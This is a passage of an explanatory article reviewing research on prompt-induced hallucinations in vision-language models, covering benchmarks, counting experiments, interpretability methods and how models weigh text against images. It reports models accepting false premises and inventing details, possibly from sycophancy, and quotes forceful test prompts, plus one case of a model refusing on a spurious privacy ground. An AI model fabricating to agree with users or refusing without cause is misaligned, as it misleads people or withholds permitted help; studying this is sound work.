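# Prompt-induced hallucinations in multimodal models and how their internal mechanisms differ between models

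## What is a prompt-induced hallucination?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. These models sometimes describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucinations. A prompt-induced hallucination occurs when the user's prompt states or assumes something false about the image, and this leads the model to describe it as if it were there.

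When a user shows a model a photograph of three waterlilies and asks how many there are, the model answers three. But when the user writes "Describe the four waterlilies in the image", the same model describes four. The wrong number is a false premise, a statement or assumption about the image that the image contradicts. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues (2026) tested for this pattern in three open models of about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. They first asked each model how many objects an image contained and kept only the images that it counted correctly. Then they told it to describe N + k objects "in the image", where N is the true number and k runs from 1 to 5. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model described N + k objects without correcting the number.

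Something similar happens in people. Elizabeth Loftus found in 1975 that a question which presupposes an object makes people more likely to report later that they saw it, even if it was never there. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to test ten vision-language models, and all of them were vulnerable, including some released well after the three above. The comparison with people is limited because Loftus's subjects were reporting from memory, while a model still has the image in its input when it answers.

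### Failures that look similar

A wrong description of an image can have other causes, and three of them are easy to confuse with a false premise.

The model may misperceive the image. Wang, Cui and colleagues use a picture that contains a newspaper but no magazine. If a user asks neutrally whether there is a magazine and the model says yes, it has mistaken the newspaper for a magazine because the two look similar.

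A model may also expect an object because it often appears alongside others that are present. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) gives the example of a picture with a table but no chair. A model that answers yes to "Is there a chair?" may be relying on how often tables and chairs appeared together in its training data.

A model may also answer from a stored prior, which is what it learned in training about how things generally are. For example, it may call a strawberry red when the image shows one recoloured blue, because strawberries are usually red. Here the image conflicts with the model's own knowledge, and the prompt contains no error.

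A prompt-induced hallucination occurs when a model accepts a falsehood in its prompt. For example, a model does this if it replies "brown" when asked "What is the color of the chair?" about an image that has no chair.

To separate these causes, Khayatan and colleagues ask four questions about every image. For a baseball scene with no caps in it, the first two are about a baseball bat (present) and a statue (absent and out of place). Errors on these questions suggest poor perception. The third is about a baseball cap, which is absent but would fit the scene, so a wrong yes suggests learned associations. The fourth is what logo appears on the batter's cap, which falsely presupposes that there is a cap. This design doesn't fully separate the causes, because the scene already makes a cap likely, and a model that invents a logo may be relying on that association as well as on the wording. Wang,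 Cui and colleagues address this by asking the same kind of leading question about a randomly chosen absent object, which shows the effect of the premise with less influence from the scene.

Counting tasks avoid most of this difficulty, because three waterlilies don't suggest a fourth in the way that a table suggests a chair. The preliminary question is still needed to filter out pictures that the model miscounts. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, counts correctly in only 48% of the pictures that show seven objects, so without the filter many supposed hallucinations would be ordinary miscounts. Some perceptual weakness remains after filtering, because a model can give the right count with little confidence.

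### Is the model only following an instruction?

Rudman and colleagues argue that a vision-language model hallucinates if it describes four waterlilies on request when the picture shows fewer. They accept that a text-only model given the same request would only be following an instruction, but they see two differences. First, the prompt contains the words "in the image", so the answer is a claim about a particular picture and can be false. Second, the models invent details of the extra objects. When the picture showed two wine glasses, Qwen2-VL described 52 of them in a grid of 13 rows and 4 columns. For a picture of two pairs of leggings, it added a third pair, white and without any pattern. Janus-Pro described four children, including their shirts, when the picture showed two.

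The invented details are better evidence of hallucination than the repeated number. A user who writes "the four waterlilies" may have miscounted, and an assistant might repeat "four" to avoid quibbling, but politeness would not lead it to invent a pair of leggings. However, the study scores an answer by the first number in it that the model does not negate, so repeating "four" counts the same as describing a flower that does not exist. The descriptions of glasses and leggings are only examples, and it is unclear how many of the scored answers contain invented details.

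Calling the answer a hallucination also does not explain why the model gave it. Sycophancy, a trained habit of agreeing with users, could be part of the cause, and so could a simpler tendency to copy numbers from the prompt. Researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish between such explanations.

### How a vision-language model works

Most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient.

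The image encoder divides the picture into small squares (patches) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The connector, which many papers call a projector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches in a 64 × 64 grid. The model then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 image tokens.

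A token is the unit of input that a language model processes. A text token is a word or part of one. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common design in which the image tokens come before the text tokens and the language model processes them as one sequence. This language model is called the backbone. Developers usually take one already trained on text alone and train it further on images paired with text. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use Qwen2 as their backbone, while Janus-Pro uses DeepSeek-LLM.

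The backbone is a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The adding happens in two steps. First come the attention heads, which are the only components that move information from one position to another. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and then brings over a transformed mixture of what it finds there, in proportion to the weights. Afterwards a second component, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step as

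x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_H(x)

where x is the residual stream that enters the layer, x′ is the stream after the attention step, and each h is the contribution of one of the layer's H heads. The sum matters later on. Because every head adds its own term, an experimenter can take out one term and leave the others in place. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, starting from zero, so L0H3 is head 3 in the first layer. GPT-2 small, an old text model that serves as the standard test case in this field, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads altogether.

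A position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones. When the image comes before the prompt, so the image tokens can't receive any information from the prompt, the backbone's image-token representations of the three waterlilies are the same whether the user writes "three" or "four". The false word can have an effect only at the text positions, where attention heads can read from both the prompt and the image.

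The model predicts its next token from the residual stream at the last token of the input, the answer position. A final step, the unembedding, turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs again to predict the following one. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) concludes that the information the encoder extracts from an image can inform the answer only if it reaches this last position. In the waterlilies example, attention heads have to gather "three" from the image tokens, while they can fetch "four" directly from a word in the prompt.

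### How researchers look inside

Most of the evidence about what happens between input and answer comes from three methods. All three require access to a model's internal states, which is partly why nearly all the internal evidence on prompt-induced hallucination comes from open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters rather than large commercial systems. Researchers usually explain these methods with the sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a language model completes with "Rome".

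The logit lens reads an intermediate state as a prediction of words. It applies the unembedding, which normally runs only after the last layer, to an earlier layer and shows which words the model would favour if it stopped there. In Lincroft and colleagues' readout for a parallel prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This suggests that the model has already retrieved the tower's location, but it does not show that the model will use that information. Later layers can overwrite a word that leads at layer 10, and information that the model does rely on may never appear among the top words.

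Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal state to produce its answer. The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, saves one internal state, and then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved state in place of the original. In the example of Lincroft and colleagues, the second run now answers "Paris", so the copied state was enough to change the city. What the experiment can find depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that two prompts that differ only in the landmark reveal components that handle the landmark, but not components that register that the sentence is in English or that it asks for a place. Copying a state from a normal run into a disturbed one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the disturbed run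 into the normal one tests whether the normal state is necessary to keep it. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

Patching one component also doesn't show how it works together with another. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) give the hypothetical example of a head that, when patched, shifts the balance between two answers by 0.5. Experiments that patch one head at a time generally cannot show whether the shift would be the same if an earlier head had changed. Sometimes the effect stays nearly the same. When the researchers changed both heads in a well-studied pair in GPT-2 small, the later head's effect moved by a median of only 2.6% of its usual size.

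Ablation means removing a component's contribution and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. If the model stops answering "Rome" when an experimenter removes a certain head, its answer to this prompt depended on that head, though perhaps only because the head carries something as general as the language of the sentence. Experimenters can replace the head's output with zero (zero ablation) or with its average (mean ablation). Wang, Variengien and colleagues prefer the average, since zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on a head's usual level of output. Mean ablation removes information that varies from case to case, such as which name a head passes on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name.

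A head can contribute to a model's output even if ablating it has little effect. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads are largely responsible for producing the name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads made up the difference. Researchers disagree about whether to call this self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues, based on one true-or-false task, that nothing reacts to the damage and that the removal only releases an opposing effect that was already present. On either account, the drop after an ablation is a poor measure of what a head contributes in the intact model.

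A large effect also needs checking. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way of programming an ablation in GPT-2 small removes a slice of all the heads' mixed output instead of one head. The five most important heads by that method did not overlap with the five found by the correct one. Even with the correct method, the heads whose removal hurt a copying task most did not reliably matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: a correlation, a finding that a component's state contains some information, an effect under intervention, an effect specific to the task, and an account of what the component does. A successful ablation reaches the third level, and the last two require further experiments.

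### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Suppose that two models both describe four waterlilies where there are three. Someone who says that the same mechanism is at work in both could mean at least four things:

- The behaviour is the same. Both models repeat the false number under similar conditions. This is a fact about outputs, and quite different internal processes could produce it.
- The relative depth is the same. The components responsible lie at a similar fraction of the way through each model, for instance in the first tenth of the layers.
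- The functional role is the same. Each model has components that do the same job, such as carrying the number from the prompt to the answer position, wherever they are located.
- The individual heads are the same. L0H3 is responsible in one model and L0H3 is responsible in the other.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes similar distinctions and adds others, such as whether components emerge at the same stage of training. Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit. Even under favourable conditions, models can match in one of these senses but not in another. Trott compared text models that differed only in size and in the random numbers from which training began, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at about the same time in every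 model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training text. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others.

Unlike the other three comparisons, comparing individual heads by number only makes sense if the models' backbones share a training origin. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds its heads' contributions together, so swapping the complete weights of head 3 and head 17 leaves its output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this symmetry formally. Which head ends up performing which function depends on the random start of training. If two developers train their backbones separately, L0H3 in one has no more to do with L0H3 in the other than with any other head in that layer.

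When two models share a backbone, both began as copies of the same trained weights, so L0H3 in each descends from the same original head. Matching head numbers are then evidence of a common origin, but they don't prove a common role, because each developer's further training on images can change what a head does or how later layers use its output. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) shows that, of the heads in Gemma 3 12B most active in looking up text elsewhere in the input, some were already among the most active before vision-language training and others were new to the group.

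Rudman and colleagues found that head L0H24 is among the ten heads whose removal most often corrects the count in LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The first two models share Qwen2, so this may well be one head that both inherited, but the matching number in Janus-Pro is a coincidence.

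## How often does a false prompt override the image?

A false prompt overrides the image in anywhere from under a fifth of cases to nearly all of them, depending on the model, what is false and how researchers count. Khayatan and colleagues tested models on HalluScope, the benchmark with the four questions about the baseball scene. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, rejected about 6% of false premises, while Qwen3-VL, from 2025, rejected about 82%.

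### How HalluScope chooses a baseball cap

Software chooses the present object and the two absent ones for each picture. Khayatan and colleagues made two sets of 3,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes, selecting images whose captions differed as much as possible. The candidate objects came from COCO's human-checked labels in one set and from an object detector, Florence-2, in the other.

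A second detector, Grounding DINO, then searched each picture for each candidate object. An object counted as absent if the detector found no matching region, and as present if it found one with a confidence above 0.6. For cases in between, Qwen2-VL-7B judged whether the object was there, using the cropped region and a description of the whole picture. In the baseball picture, the first detector listed a baseball cap, sunglasses, a chair, a belt, a bat and a person, and the check removed the cap.

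To find the absent object that fits a scene best, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of objects goes together:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of pictures that contain both objects, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares that contain each one. The value, called pointwise mutual information, is positive if the two objects appear together more often than they would by chance. An absent object's score is the sum of its positive values with everything in the scene. In the baseball picture, the cap scored highest. The bat had the strongest link to the cap, so it became the present object, and the statue was picked at random from the absent objects.

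The first three questions ask for a yes or no. GPT-5 mini used the picture's caption and the name of the missing object to write the question about the logo, which the tested model answers in its own words. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the answer indicates that a cap is present. If it doesn't, the answer counts as rejecting the premise.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both sets.

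| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

Molmo-7B-D, another open model, rejected between 24% and 29% of false premises. It was also the only model that did not score well on recognition, correctly denying only 76.5% of the unrelated absent objects in the Florence-2 set.

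### Do the models fail to see that the object is missing?

The last two columns of the table concern the same object in the same picture. Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly answers yes to the direct question in about 15% of pictures, but it accepts the false premise in 42%. So in at least 27% of pictures, the model correctly says the cap is absent when asked directly but accepts it when the question presupposes it. Poor perception doesn't explain those cases. The argument is weaker for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scores 58.5% on the yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would score 50%, so this is little evidence that the model can tell when a plausible object is missing.

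In *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 of 150 false premises while answering questions, but caught 138 when asked only about what each question assumed. Some of the gain could come from a greater readiness to object, since the separate check also raised false alarms. But it did so on only 4% of the questions with true premises, so most of the extra catches were false premises that the model could detect but did not reject when answering. On a different benchmark, VistaQA, the false-alarm rate rose to 13%.

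HalluScope's absolute rates are uncertain because of how the answers are scored. GPT-5 mini scores each answer without seeing the question or the image, and it is told to count an object as absent if the answer is ambiguous or doesn't mention it. A model that answers "Nike" to the question about the logo has accepted that there is a cap, but its answer could be scored as a rejection. The true rejection rates may therefore be lower than reported, which would make the gap between the questions larger.

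Errors in the object labels could unfairly lower a model's score. If the cap that the first detector found is really there, a model that describes its logo is right but gets no credit. Qwen2-VL-7B also has an advantage, because it helped decide the doubtful cases and was also one of the models tested.

### Larger and commercial models

The models above are small and open, but Wang and colleagues also included some commercial ones in PVFH-Bench, which has 258 pictures. Its main false premises concern lookalikes, which are absent objects that resemble one in the picture. For a picture of a newspaper, a question might ask which side of the newspaper the magazine is on. The researchers tested ten models, five of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of fifteen configurations. On average, these recognised the real object 97.4% of the time and correctly said the lookalike was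 absent 77.8% of the time. They rejected 72.8% of false premises about a randomly chosen absent object, but only 43.5% of those about the lookalike.

Qwen3.5-Plus, a commercial model, did best on the lookalike premises with 74.8%, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B did worst with 1.9%. Qwen3.5-Plus may have led partly because the researchers used it to pick the object pairs.

With written reasoning, the five models' average rejection rate for lookalike premises fell from 60.9% to 40.2%, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rate fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons at length can come to treat a weak visual resemblance as evidence that the object is present. But when the absent object was random, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B rejected more premises than the ordinary version did, 87.2% compared with 81.4%. The two versions were trained separately, so reasoning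 is not the only difference.

Without written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B rejects between 45% and 81% of false premises across these tests. A single rate for this kind of hallucination means little unless the type of premise is also given.

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of model families, with tests of 20 models, including commercial GPT and Gemini models. Each conversation has ten turns about one image. The user describes an object correctly in the first three turns, then makes the same mistake in each of the other seven, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models corrected about 56% of mistakes about what an object is, 41% about a property such as its colour, and 15% about where it is. They wrongly corrected only about 1% of the accurate descriptions. When the researchers varied the wording, the correction rate for location stayed low,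 but the difference between identity and property did not hold up.

The 15% figure does not imply a hallucination rate of 85%. If someone asks about "the dog on the left" and the only dog is on the right, a model can work out which dog the person means and answer truthfully without mentioning the mistake. Ma and colleagues call this cooperation and do not count it as an error. The baseball cap question can't be answered this way, because there is no cap the user could mean.

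Neither benchmark covers the commercial models released in the autumn of 2026.

### Does a more forceful prompt make it worse?

Some prompts contain a false premise and also press the model to act on it. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this pressure in *Tone Matters* using Ghost-100, a set of artificial images, each missing one crucial detail. The study used six categories of 100 images. In some images, a name badge is illegible or a clock can't be read, so any specific name or time the model gives is invented.

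The researchers gave each image five prompts of increasing force. For the badge they were:

1. a yes-or-no question about whether the name is clearly visible
2. a polite request to attempt to transcribe it
3. an instruction to transcribe it accurately
4. a statement that the model is "required" to provide it
5. an order to provide it immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation"

The test covered three open models: MiniCPM-V 2.6-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Human annotators judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. In all three models, hallucinations were much more common with the second prompt than with the first. Later prompts were more forceful still, but the rate fell at the third prompt in Qwen3-VL, at the fourth in Qwen2-VL and only at the fifth in MiniCPM-V.

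A separate severity score, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (an elaborate fabrication), also rose and fell unevenly. MiniCPM-V's score peaked at the fourth prompt and then fell, while both Qwen models still had high scores at the fifth.

Hong and colleagues suggest that very aggressive wording triggers refusals that the models learned in safety training. In an example that supports this, a model ordered to read the badge declined because disclosing the name could compromise privacy, although no name was legible. A refusal therefore need not come from looking at the image. The sharp rise at the second prompt is also hard to attribute to pressure, because the premise and the task change along with the tone. The first prompt asks whether the name can be read, while the second assumes that it can and asks for a transcription.

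### False text beside the question

A falsehood can also reach the model in a separate passage, such as a wrong caption or a misleading web page. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, had GPT-4o write two descriptions for each image and question, one true and one false. Either description was enough to answer the question without the image. They tested ten models of the 2024 generation and warned them that the text might contain errors.

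On general questions about photographs, a false description cut the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 79.5% to 28.7% and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 85.5% to 50.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. On mathematical questions about figures, even GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 41.2%.

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text" and measure it with a text preference ratio. They take the cases in which a model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone, and then supply both:

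TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image)

where p_text is the share of cases in which the model now gives its text answer, and p_image the share in which it gives its image answer. The ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 10% for Claude Sonnet. For Qwen2-VL-7B it was only 29%, even though that model lost 35 points of accuracy. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so a low value doesn't mean that false text did no harm.

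The models tended to follow the text when they had high confidence in the text answer and low confidence in the image answer, and to follow the image in the opposite case, so "blind" is too strong a word for their reliance on text. Larger models relied on text somewhat less. In the LLaVA-NeXT series, the text preference ratio fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 68% at 34 billion. Placing the text before the image increased the preference for text in Phi-3.5, the only model in which Deng and colleagues varied the order.

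They also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose that a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples with images, and that ε measures the error that arises from learning both together. Their upper bound on the model's expected error contains the term

N/(N + M) · ε for inputs with images, and M/(N + M) · ε for text alone.

Because N is usually far larger than M, nearly all of this error falls on inputs with images. This makes a bias towards text plausible but doesn't prove it, since the result only limits how large the overall error can be. It doesn't show which source the model follows when the text and image disagree.

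### False statements in the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a mistake there adds text that conflicts with the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) planted such mistakes by starting the model's working with one false sentence and letting the model continue. As with a false prompt, the model has to choose between a written claim and what the image shows, though this isn't strictly a prompt-induced hallucination because the user has said nothing false.

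The 3,000 items were divided equally among photographs, statistical charts and mathematics problems printed as images. One photograph showed a tennis player in black shorts, and the planted sentence described them as blue. One printed problem asked for x in 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the planted sentence gave the exponent on the left as 10, which would change the answer from 4 to 5. For the charts, the planted sentence misstated one value.

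The researchers tested ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-4.1V-9B, MiMo-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-8B, Kimi-VL-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-VL. For each model, they counted only the items it solved both without a planted sentence and with a true one. As a further control, they planted a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. The table gives the average percentages.

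| Domain | Correct after a neutral sentence | Correct after a false sentence | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 |
| Mathematics | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 |

On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered the right answer in 84% of cases and ERNIE-4.5-VL in 16%. Within the Qwen3.5 series, recovery rose from 14% at 2 billion parameters to 37% at 4 billion, stayed there at 9 billion, and reached 50% at 35 billion.

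On photographs where a model had given its original answer with a probability above 99%, it recovered in only 47.5% of cases on average, so uncertainty about the image doesn't account for the failures. The models also don't simply trust whatever they have written. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description of the scene, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%, with Qwen3.6-35B as the one exception. The researchers had made some descriptions easier by adding a clause that stated the missing fact, but the gap was still about 30 points on descriptions that needed no addition.

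Lyu and colleagues also moved the false sentence from the model's own working into the user's prompt, which made the experiment a test of prompt-induced hallucination. On a subset of the items, the models then answered correctly an average of 51.5% of the time for photographs, 89.5% for charts and 88.5% for mathematics. The photograph average was close to the 47.1% they reached on the same items with the sentence in their own working, but individual models changed in opposite directions. Kimi-VL-A3B rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B fell from 84% to 37%. How well a model catches its own errors is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a user's errors.

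Recovery also depended on how the planted sentence was worded. Most models recovered less often when it began with "Looking at the image". When it presented the claim as a condition given by the problem, recovery on photographs fell by 40 points in InternVL3.5-8B and rose by 38 points in Kimi-VL-A3B.

The evidence for video is more limited. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in which video models corrected fewer than 10% of the errors planted in their reasoning.

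### Can models learn to check?

Lyu and colleagues measured whether models that adopt a false statement have stopped attending to the image, which could explain the error. They tested four models across the three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, they found no clear difference in attention to the image between runs that recovered and runs that did not. In MiMo-VL-7B, attention was about as concentrated on the object in question when the model got it wrong as when it got it right. InternVL3.5-8B attended to the object more in the runs that recovered. In almost all the failed runs, the working did not mention that the claim and the image disagreed.

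Increasing attention to the image had little effect. The researchers doubled the weight on image tokens in two models and also tried a method that adjusts the weight at each step. These changes moved recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points.

Adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" worked better. It raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points in all ten models, and on charts by as much as 30 points in ERNIE-4.5-VL. But it also made some models less accurate when the planted sentence was true. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy in that case fell from 100% to 79.6%, and its recovery rate on false sentences fell by 14.5 points. Just telling a model where to look seems to do less. When Deng and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text, its average text preference fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

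Training had the largest effect. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples of checking a false sentence against the image and returning to the right answer. Recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% in MiMo-VL-7B. Control versions, trained on the same items with true sentences, reached only 69.6% and 58.8%, so the gain came from the examples of checking and not from extra training. The gain carried over to sentences beginning with "Looking at the image", which the training had not included. With both wordings, however, the false sentence was part of the model's own reasoning, so this result doesn't establish that the training protects against a false prompt.

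Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that mixed true, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% with false descriptions but fell from 92.3% to 87.6% with true ones, presumably because the model also relied less on correct text.

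## When does a model follow the prompt instead of the image?

In counting tasks, a model is much more likely to follow a false prompt when the picture contains more than four objects. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues tested models on CountBench, a set of 491 captioned pictures for testing how well models count. For each picture that a model counted correctly, the false prompt gave a number, written as a digit, that was one to five too high.

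### The four-object threshold

When a picture showed two, three or four objects, the models usually gave the true number even when the prompt stated a wrong one. They followed the prompt in about 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it overstated the count by one. For example, if a picture shows three waterlilies, a model may describe four if the prompt says four, but it will usually describe three if the prompt says eight.

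Above four objects, the size of the overstatement made little difference. The models repeated the prompt's number in up to 80 to 90% of cases, and true counts fell to near zero. The averages over all counts are less extreme:

| Model | Gave the prompt's number (%) | Gave the true number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 | 37.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | 30.5 |

LLaVA-OneVision can't have followed the prompt 80% of the time across all the larger counts. If it had, and had also failed in 20% of cases with smaller counts, its average would be above 50%.

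Rudman and colleagues also tried overstating the count by 10, 20 and 50. When the picture contained more than about four objects, the models still mostly repeated the false number, and in one case a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. LLaVA-OneVision repeated these large errors less often than the other two models. It sometimes gave the true count, but when there were many objects it still gave the prompt's number more often. All the false counts were too high, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would also follow a count that was too low.

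### Does low confidence explain it?

Rudman and colleagues trace the copying to a few attention heads. They also propose that models follow the prompt when they are less sure of their own count. They asked each model how many objects were in the image and recorded the probability it assigned to the true number and to each of the next five numbers. With up to four objects, the models gave the true number a high probability and the others low ones. With five or more, they gave the true number a lower probability and the numbers above it higher ones, even though they still counted these images correctly.

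They then checked, picture by picture, whether these probabilities predicted which false prompts a model would follow. The correlation was 0.46 in Janus-Pro, 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and only 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision. Squaring these values gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 21%, 14% and 1%. The researchers don't say whether they used the probability of the true number or of the prompt's number, and a positive correlation supports their explanation only if they used the prompt's number.

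The result for LLaVA-OneVision makes it harder to explain prompt-following in all three models by low confidence. This model also becomes less confident and follows the prompt more often when a picture has more than four objects, but its confidence about a particular picture barely correlates with whether it follows a false prompt about that picture. The low correlation doesn't rule out confidence as a cause, because a correlation can also be low when one of the measures varies little. Still, the same four-object threshold could have different causes in different models.

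The higher correlations don't establish a cause either. Pictures with many objects lead to both lower confidence and more copying, so the two would be correlated even if some other feature of large numbers caused the copying. Uncertainty alone also has difficulty explaining the fifty-nine cats, since a model that divides its probability among eight, nine and ten cats should still give fifty-nine a very low probability. A better test would vary how clear the evidence is while keeping the question the same.

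### Uncertainty about each source

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the text and the image separately. The questions in their main dataset are about the colour of a shape, such as a red square. The square is large and fully visible in the easiest images, and small, partly hidden or surrounded by other shapes in harder ones. The text gives a different colour, either directly or through a clue, such as saying that the square is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

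The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Each model answered once from the text alone, with entropy H_t, and once from the image alone, with entropy H_v. The relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If H_t is 0.5 and H_v is 1.5, for example, ΔH is −1, which means that the model is more certain about the text.

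In all six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models tested, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which a model followed the text and the image equally often. It was close to zero or above it in the LLaVA models. In the Qwen-VL models it was below zero, so the text had to be easier than the image for these models to follow it half the time.

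A model can follow the image more often than another without having a stronger preference for images. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but largely because more of these images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, which means it preferred images more strongly at equal difficulty. This preference isn't completely fixed, since the balance points moved closer to zero on items with high total entropy.

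Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to count how often the leading answer switched between the text's colour and the image's colour from one layer to the next. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 switches near its balance point and 0.71 further away. The researchers attribute models' divided choices near that point to this switching. But when two answers are nearly tied, a small change between layers can reverse their order, so the switching may only be a sign of the tie.

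### A rule for combining text and image

A gradual shift from one source to the other could come from different strategies. A model might always use the source it is more certain about, or it might combine the two. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, compared these possibilities. Their preferred rule comes from research on how people combine what they see, hear and touch:

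s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here s is the log of the ratio of the text answer's probability to the image answer's probability when the model has both the text and the image, so a positive value favours the text. The prior π₀ is this log ratio when the model has only the question. The evidence e_T is the change from π₀ when only the text is added, and e_V is the change when only the image is added, which is usually negative.

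The weights β_T and β_V measure how much the text and the image each count when the model has both. An ideal Bayesian observer that treated them as independent evidence would give each a weight of 1. The "bias" in the title refers to deviations from 1.

The researchers used 2,765 questions about scanned documents (DocVQA), everyday photographs (VQAv2) and real-world scenes (RealworldQA). Each question came with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They blurred the images and randomly replaced words in the passages, using six levels of each. They estimated the weights from cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the model's preferences on new questions where both were degraded.

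The table applies the rule to Qwen3.5-4B, using its average evidence and prior on undamaged inputs.

| | Documents | Real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Text: weight × evidence | 0.542 × 4.357 = 2.36 | 0.477 × 4.768 = 2.27 |
| Image: weight × evidence | 0.820 × (−3.029) = −2.48 | 0.707 × (−1.653) = −1.17 |
| Prior | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.05 | 1.00 |

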